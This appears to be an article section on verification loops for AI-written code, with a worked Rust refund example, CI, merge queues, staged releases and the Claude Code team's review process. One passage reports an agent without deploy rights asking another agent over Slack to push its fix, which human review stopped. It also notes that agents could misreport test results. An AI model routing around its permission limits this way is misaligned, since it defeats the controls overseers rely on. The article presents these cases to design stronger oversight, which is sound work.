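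Randomly choosing which changes people review before merge also makes it possible to compare reviewed changes with unreviewed ones, a comparison that Meta and Vercel lack. At RADAR's peak volume, sending 4% of diffs to human reviewers would produce 1,000 reviews a day.

The team can estimate *p* × *c* without guessing either number by using the share of sampled changes in which reviewers find a serious fault. Suppose it merges 230 low-tier changes a week. Auditing five of them costs $375, while reviewing them all would cost $17,250. After a year it has audited 260 changes. If three contained serious faults, *p* × *c* is about 1.2%. At $50,000 a fault, each review is then worth nearly $600 but costs only $75, so the tier is far too wide.

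If the 260 audits find nothing, *p* × *c* is probably below 1.15%. At $75 a review, that justifies skipping review only if a serious fault would cost less than about $6,500. If a fault could cost more, the team needs more audits or tighter limits on what the change can affect.

If an audit finds even one change in the wrong tier, such as an edit to login code in the lowest tier, the team should also search for similar changes that have already merged, review them, and add a rule to catch future ones.

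## What does a complete verification loop contain, from task to release?

Code that moves money belongs in the highest risk tier, so a change to it should go through almost every kind of check. Suppose an online shop pays refunds with the Rust function below, in which amounts are whole dollars.

```rust
fn refund(order: &mut Order, amount: u32) -> Result<(), RefundError> {
    if amount > order.paid {
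        return Err(RefundError::TooMuch);
    }
    payments::send_back(order.id, amount)?;
    order.refunded += amount;
    Ok(())
}
```

A shop's refund function compares each refund with the amount paid but ignores earlier refunds, so a customer who paid $100 can get $60 back twice. The shop asks a coding agent to make sure partial refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid.

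### Before the edit

The loop starts with acceptance criteria, the conditions that the finished change must meet. The shop's payments manager writes three of them before anyone touches the code:

- The refunds on an order never exceed the sum paid.
- A refund that brings the total to exactly that sum goes through.
- A refund that fails leaves the order unchanged.

An agent could have satisfied the first criterion by allowing only one refund per order, but the second rules that out. The list doesn't cover a refund where the payment service sends the money but its reply never arrives, because the manager did not think of that case. The evidence from this step is the list of criteria, with its author's name and a date earlier than the first code commit.

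The agent then turns the criteria into tests, and the manager approves the expected results. One draft test fails on the old code, but the failure message shows that this is only because the sample order has no payment attached, so even the first refund fails. The corrected test fails for the right reason, because the old code allows a second refund of $60 when it should return an error. On its own, this test would still pass a fix that records only the latest refund, which would wrongly allow three refunds of $40. The team keeps the commit that contains the tests, along with the failure log.

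### From the edit to the reviewed diff

The agent changes the condition to `amount > order.paid - order.refunded`. File permissions prevent it from editing the approved tests, but not from making a mistake in the files it is allowed to change. This step produces a diff with a commit identifier.

The new line gives the wrong result for orders where the old fault has already let refunds exceed the payment. For an order with $100 paid and $120 refunded, the result should be −20, which an unsigned number can't hold. A Rust program built for release normally wraps round to about 4.3 billion instead, so the shop would approve almost any further refund on that order. The compiler accepts this, but Clippy, Rust's standard linter, has an optional rule that flags such arithmetic. The agent switches to `saturating_sub`, which stops at zero.

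Neither tool detects that two of the shop's servers can each load the same order and approve a refund at the same time, because Rust's ownership rules apply only within one running program. The evidence here is the build log and a list of new findings and suppressions.

The tests catch a different mistake. While editing, the agent moved the line that records the refund above the call to the payment service. When a stand-in for that service declines a refund, the order still shows the money as returned, and a test of the third criterion fails. A property test also tries thousands of random sequences of refunds. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends such tests for rules that must always hold, such as an account balance never going negative. But the stand-in always replies, so no test covers a lost reply. The test log should give the command, the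 exit code and the number of tests that ran, failed or did not run.

For the clean-diff review, an agent in a new session receives the criteria and the diff, and looks up every caller of `refund`. It finds that `cancel_order` always requests the full sum paid, so cancelling a partly refunded order used to return too much and, with the new change, would return nothing. The author changes `cancel_order` to request only the remainder. The reviewer misses the problem with two servers because nothing in the repository shows how many are running. Each finding goes into the record with the input that triggers it and what the author did about it.

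### CI, approval and merging

CI starts from a fresh machine, where the tests fail because they load a file of sample orders that the agent never committed. They pass once the agent commits the file. CI uses the same stand-in for the payment service, so it doesn't test the real service either. The CI result must include the exact commit tested.

The file's path puts the change in the critical tier, which requires approval from two people. *Claude Approvals*, Anthropic's documentation for a tool that counts approvals, also uses billing code as an example of code that needs two people. The change's author can be one of the two, so a team that wants two reviewers besides the author has to write a stricter rule. The tool's conditions can't depend on CI results, so CI has to remain a separate requirement.

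One approver, who works on the shop's servers, asks what happens if two clerks refund the same order at once. The agent adds a database lock that makes the second refund wait for the first. This new commit cancels the earlier approvals and goes through all the checks again. Neither approver thinks of the lost reply. The record includes both approvers' names, the tier and the rule that set it.

Meanwhile a colleague has merged a feature for exchanges. It lets a customer return an item, pay for another and return that too, but it doesn't add the second payment to `order.paid`. The feature's test, which makes two $100 refunds, passed with the old refund function. The two changes edit different files, so Git combines them without a conflict. Each passed CI separately, but the exchange test fails on the combined code.

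A merge queue catches clashes between changes by testing each change on top of the latest main branch and any changes ahead of it in the queue before merging it. A clash that no test covers would still get through. The queue provides a second set of test results as evidence, this time for the merged commit.

Such clashes become more common when many agents work at once. *High-Throughput Agents Need a Routed Monorepo* points out that agents in separate workspaces can choose the same number for a database migration even though each run succeeds. Queues can also cause delays, because a change that takes long to test holds up those behind it. Uber's *Bypassing large diffs in SubmitQueue* describes a queue that lands thousands of commits a day by testing possible combinations in parallel. Uber lets other changes overtake a slow one if the queue has already tested the possible outcomes.

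### Release and what follows

The shop releases the new code behind a switch, a setting that turns it on for chosen orders without another release. The team turns it on for staff orders first, then for 5% of all refunds. Within days the new code rejects refunds on some old orders. The shop had imported these orders from an earlier system that recorded refunds in cents, so a past refund of $5 looks like $500. Nobody had noticed because the old function didn't read the past refund amount when it checked a refund. The team turns the switch off, corrects the data and starts again.

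A small release can easily miss a rare fault. If the shop makes 400 refunds a day and one reply in 2,000 gets lost, running the new code on 5% of refunds for a week covers 140 refunds and has a 7% chance of including a lost reply. The team records the dates of each stage and how many refunds the old and new code rejected.

Monitoring finds the lost reply after the full release. Every night, a program compares the payment service's own records with the sums that customers paid, and it finds a customer who paid $100 and received $120 in refunds. The service had sent $60, but its reply did not arrive, so a clerk tried again and the service sent another $60. The third criterion had required the code to allow the second attempt, because the manager assumed that a refund without a reply had failed. The nightly comparison would miss a customer who was wrongly refused a refund, since no money moves.

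Turning the switch off would be a mistake here because the old code has both this fault and the original one. The team leaves the new code running and writes another fix. Rollback helps only with faults that the latest change introduced.

An agent can investigate an alert like this, but it should not be able to release its own fix. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton describes an agent that could read production logs but not deploy code. After a model upgrade, it asked another agent over Slack to push its fix, but a human review stopped the change. Anthropic concluded that the limits on an agent have to cover the other agents it can reach.

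The loop ends with a new test or rule. The second fix gives each refund a unique key, so the payment service recognises a repeated request and doesn't pay twice. The new test makes the stand-in send the money and then drop its reply, and the test must first fail on the released code. The team also adds an instruction that every request to move money must carry a key. Osmani says adding such a rule after repeated failures "(mostly)" stops them, but this rule wouldn't prevent a similar fault elsewhere, such as a confirmation email sent twice. If the team uses Claude Code's `/ship`, a person has to commit the rule because, according to Osmani, that command leaves out changes to files that set rules.

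### The record a reviewer receives

The second approver should not have to piece this history together from logs. The record could look like this:

```
Task          Refunds on one order never exceed the sum paid
Criteria      3, by the payments manager, 2 Nov; first code commit 3 Nov
Failing test  Old code, second refund of 60: expected TooMuch, observed Ok
Commit        8c41f07; 4 files, +31 -6; approved tests unchanged
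Build         Passed
Analysis      No new findings, no new suppressions
Tests         1,212 passed, 0 failed, 0 skipped; 10,000 random series
Review        1 finding fixed (cancel_order), 1 rejected, reason attached
CI            Run 7731, fresh machine, commit 8c41f07
Tier          Critical (path /payments/); 1 of 2 approvals
Not tested    The real payment service; every test uses a stand-in
Release plan  Switch refund_limit: staff, 5%, 50%, 100%
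To undo       Turn the switch off; money already sent stays sent
```

CI should fill in the results from its own logs, with a link to each log, so that the agent can't misreport them. The "Not tested" line is probably the most useful to an approver, and in this case it points towards the fault that the checks missed. After the merge, the team adds the results for the merged commit, the figures from each release stage and any faults found later.

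Some entries are judgements that no program can verify, such as whether the tests cover all three criteria. Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, suggests having the agent write an evidence file for each judgement, with the inputs it used and its reasons. CI then checks that the file exists and that the inputs have not changed. If the manager later adds a criterion about lost replies, CI fails until an agent has judged the tests again. The reasons could still be wrong, but another agent can review them later and may notice what the first missed.

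### The same loop for a spelling correction

Suppose the refund page contains the word "proccessed". The request to correct it is already a complete criterion, so a failing test would add nothing. The agent corrects the word, CI builds the site and runs the existing tests, and a reviewing agent confirms that nothing else has changed. The correction then goes through the merge queue without human approval, unless CI selects it for the random audit. It doesn't need a switch, because anyone can undo it in minutes.

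The tests are still worth running because a test or another program may depend on the misspelled word. Brief agent reviews of small changes also find problems. Anthropic reports findings on 31% of its pull requests with fewer than 50 changed lines, compared with 84% of those with more than 1,000, although probably few of the small ones were spelling corrections.

If the misspelled message is in the same file as the refund function, a path rule will require two approvals even for a one-letter fix. Keeping such messages in a separate file avoids this.

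### How the checks combine

Take 100 faulty changes and three checks that miss 50%, 40% and 50% of faults. If the misses are independent, the first check lets 50 faults through, the second lets through 20 of those, and the third lets through 10:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10

If the checks' misses overlap as much as possible, every fault that gets past the second check also gets past the other two, so 40 get through and the other two checks add nothing. It is also possible for fewer than 10 to get through, because checks that are good at catching different faults could in principle stop all 100.

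Different parts of a verification loop can miss the same problem. The criteria left out the lost reply and the stand-in never simulated it, so running more tests against the same stand-in would not have helped.

The best-measured example of checks that make different mistakes is in Jain's *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents* (2026), which builds on *R2E-Gym* (2025). An open model made 26 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified, and a verifier chose one patch. The test-based verifier ran the project's regression tests and new tests written by a second model. The model-based verifier scored each attempt from its record, without running anything.

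| How the patch was chosen | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No choice, a single attempt | 34.4% |
| By tests | 43.7% |
| By the model's score | 42.8% |
| By both | 51.0% |
| By a perfect judge | 64.4% |

On tasks where at least one of the 26 patches was correct, each verifier alone failed to choose a correct one about a third of the time, and the two together failed about a fifth of the time. On most tasks, fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished the best correct patch from the best incorrect one. The model could rank patches that passed the same tests, but the agent's confident remarks about its own work sometimes misled it. The combined method shortlisted half the patches by the model's score, ranked those by test results, and broke ties with the model's score.

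*SWE-RM (2025)* notes that another system, DeepSWE, also improved by combining the two kinds of verifier. But choosing the best of 26 patches is different from blocking a single bad one, so a team that adds a reviewer to its tests can't expect the same gain.

One of Jain's results counts against showing reviewers only the diff. The model-based verifier's score fell from 42.8% to 37.6% when it was given only the patch, but only to 41.4% when it was given everything except the agent's reasoning, so most of the benefit came from the commands and their output. The verifier was a small model trained for the purpose, and a current one may behave differently, but the result suggests giving reviewers the test logs while withholding the agent's explanations.

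Low overlap between AI reviewers is weaker evidence for using several of them than it looks, because a flagged location isn't necessarily a fault, and reviewers that raised mostly random false alarms would also seldom overlap. *AI Code Review* bases its entire argument for using several on a comparison by Osmani, in which four AI reviewers flagged 617 locations and 93.4% of them were flagged by just one of the four.

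False alarms accumulate as well. If three checks each wrongly stop 5% of correct changes, independently of one another, together they stop about 14%. A check that catches almost no faults that the others miss can therefore make the loop worse. Running every check on the same set of past faults, as when testing a reviewing agent, would show which checks overlap.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a fault that human and agent reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by staff all missed. In March 2026, the company released a change meant to clear an agent's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for over an hour. Instead, the program cleared it on every later turn, so the agent kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The fault appeared only in stale sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder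 to reproduce. Users reported the symptoms, and the company needed more than a week to find the cause.

Anthropic later reran its reviewing agent on the faulty change. With access to the other repositories involved, Claude Opus 4.7 found the fault but Opus 4.6 didn't. Anthropic decided to give its reviewers access to more repositories and to have more staff use the exact public version. Both measures provide new information, which another review under the old conditions would not have.

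### The Claude Code team's process

The fullest published example of a complete loop comes from the Claude Code team, whose process Wang described in October 2026. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code. A change passes through these stages:

1. Claude runs the tests, build and linter, and a second agent reviews the diff in a fresh context.
2. Once the pull request is open, CI repeats the checks on several platforms. Agents look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each finding. A separate review covers security. A failed CI run or an open finding from either review blocks the merge.
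3. A classifier decides whether the change needs approval from nobody, one person or two. Some paths always need a person. According to paddo, these include billing, the automatic updater and CI files, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's.
4. A merge queue runs the checks again with the change applied to the latest main branch.
5. The change goes out behind a switch, first to Anthropic's employees, then to users who have chosen the latest version, and later to those on the stable version.
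6. The author and the engineer on call watch for problems. They can turn the switch off, revert a broken build or write a fix.

The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. It tracks the median and 95th-percentile number of human approvals per pull request, along with human comments and the time spent waiting for a person. It treats reverts and incidents as limits, because saving review time is pointless if people then spend it on repairs. The team also turns past incidents into test cases for its reviewing agent. According to paddo, the team drops any change to the agent's prompt, tools or model that doesn't raise the agent's score on these cases.

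From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. If the changes had been exactly a doubling and a 40% fall, the number of reverted pull requests would still have risen by 20%.

An account like this can show that the process is workable at high volume and did not cause an obvious surge in reverts. It is more believable because Wang also reports unflattering details, such as the pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review. But there was no comparison group, and Anthropic sells the tools.

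The models also changed during those months. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, marks the public releases of Claude Fable 5 in June, Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.1 in September on a chart of merges in Anthropic's main repository. Willison guesses that such models largely explain the growth in merges. Better models, or a larger proportion of small, routine changes, might also have reduced the share of reverts on the Claude Code team, regardless of the review process.

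Clinton reports a weaker result for another Anthropic product, the website claude.ai, where the automated checks now in place would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. That leaves the rest to people, staged release and rollback.

Paddo's main criticism is that every reviewer is Claude, so several of them may make the same mistake. Clinton argues that narrowly focused reviewing agents "do not share biases and blindspots". A narrow prompt can change what an agent looks for, but it doesn't remove the model's blind spots. Anthropic could test this by having a different model review a random sample of changes that Claude has passed.

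According to InfoQ, the team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, and some practitioners also doubt that this is safe. None of the team's published measures would show whether it is.

Other companies may also find parts of the process hard to copy. In a discussion that Willison transcribed, the team said it tries features on employees first and ships only those they keep using. Most of Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code for their own work, but a shop testing a refund feature would have few employees who request refunds. It is also much easier to withdraw a feature from a coding tool than to recover a payment.

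### Where the loop works poorly

A loop that repeats its checks needs fast machines and reliable tests. If CI takes 40 minutes, the refund change spends two hours on a first run, a run after the lock and a run in the merge queue, even if nothing fails. According to Osmani, slow tests lead an agent to test larger batches of work, which makes the cause of a failure harder to find, and flaky tests lead it to rerun them instead of fixing the code. Anthropic (2026) says that source control, builds and CI became the bottleneck as it went from merging about 2,500 changes a day in May to over 30,000 in September. The company had to build its own version control system.

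Some services have no test version. The team then needs a stand-in, and one written by the agent will contain the agent's assumptions about how the service behaves. It is better to record real replies, including errors and timeouts, and replay them in tests. Without recordings, the release to the first 5% of customers is the first real test, so that stage should last longer and strictly limit the money at risk.

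Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that a solo developer on a program nobody uses yet has a different problem from a team maintaining a ten-year-old application. The old application may have few tests and no written specification, and other programs may depend on its mistakes. Its data may also be older than its code, like the refunds in cents.

A team in this position can begin with end-to-end tests of the main things users do, which Osmani would choose if a team could invest in only one kind of test. It can then run the old and new versions on a sample of real requests and have a person examine the differences. Osmani recommends ignoring irrelevant differences, such as spacing, and keeping a list of approved ones. This comparison works for the refund function only if the test can't send money. Reviewing agents may also get distracted by old faults. InfoQ mentions a reviewing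 agent on the Claude Code team that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

The loop does worst with requirements that nobody wrote down, because the checks before release don't test the criteria themselves. Eisele (2026), in *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap*, argues that work with agents needs enough specification to make correctness checkable. In the refund example, the manager had written clear criteria, but one contained a wrong assumption that more precise wording would not have revealed. A clerk who handles refunds every day might have mentioned the lost replies if anyone had asked. An agent can list the cases that the criteria leave open before it writes any code, but somebody who knows the business has to decide how to handle them.
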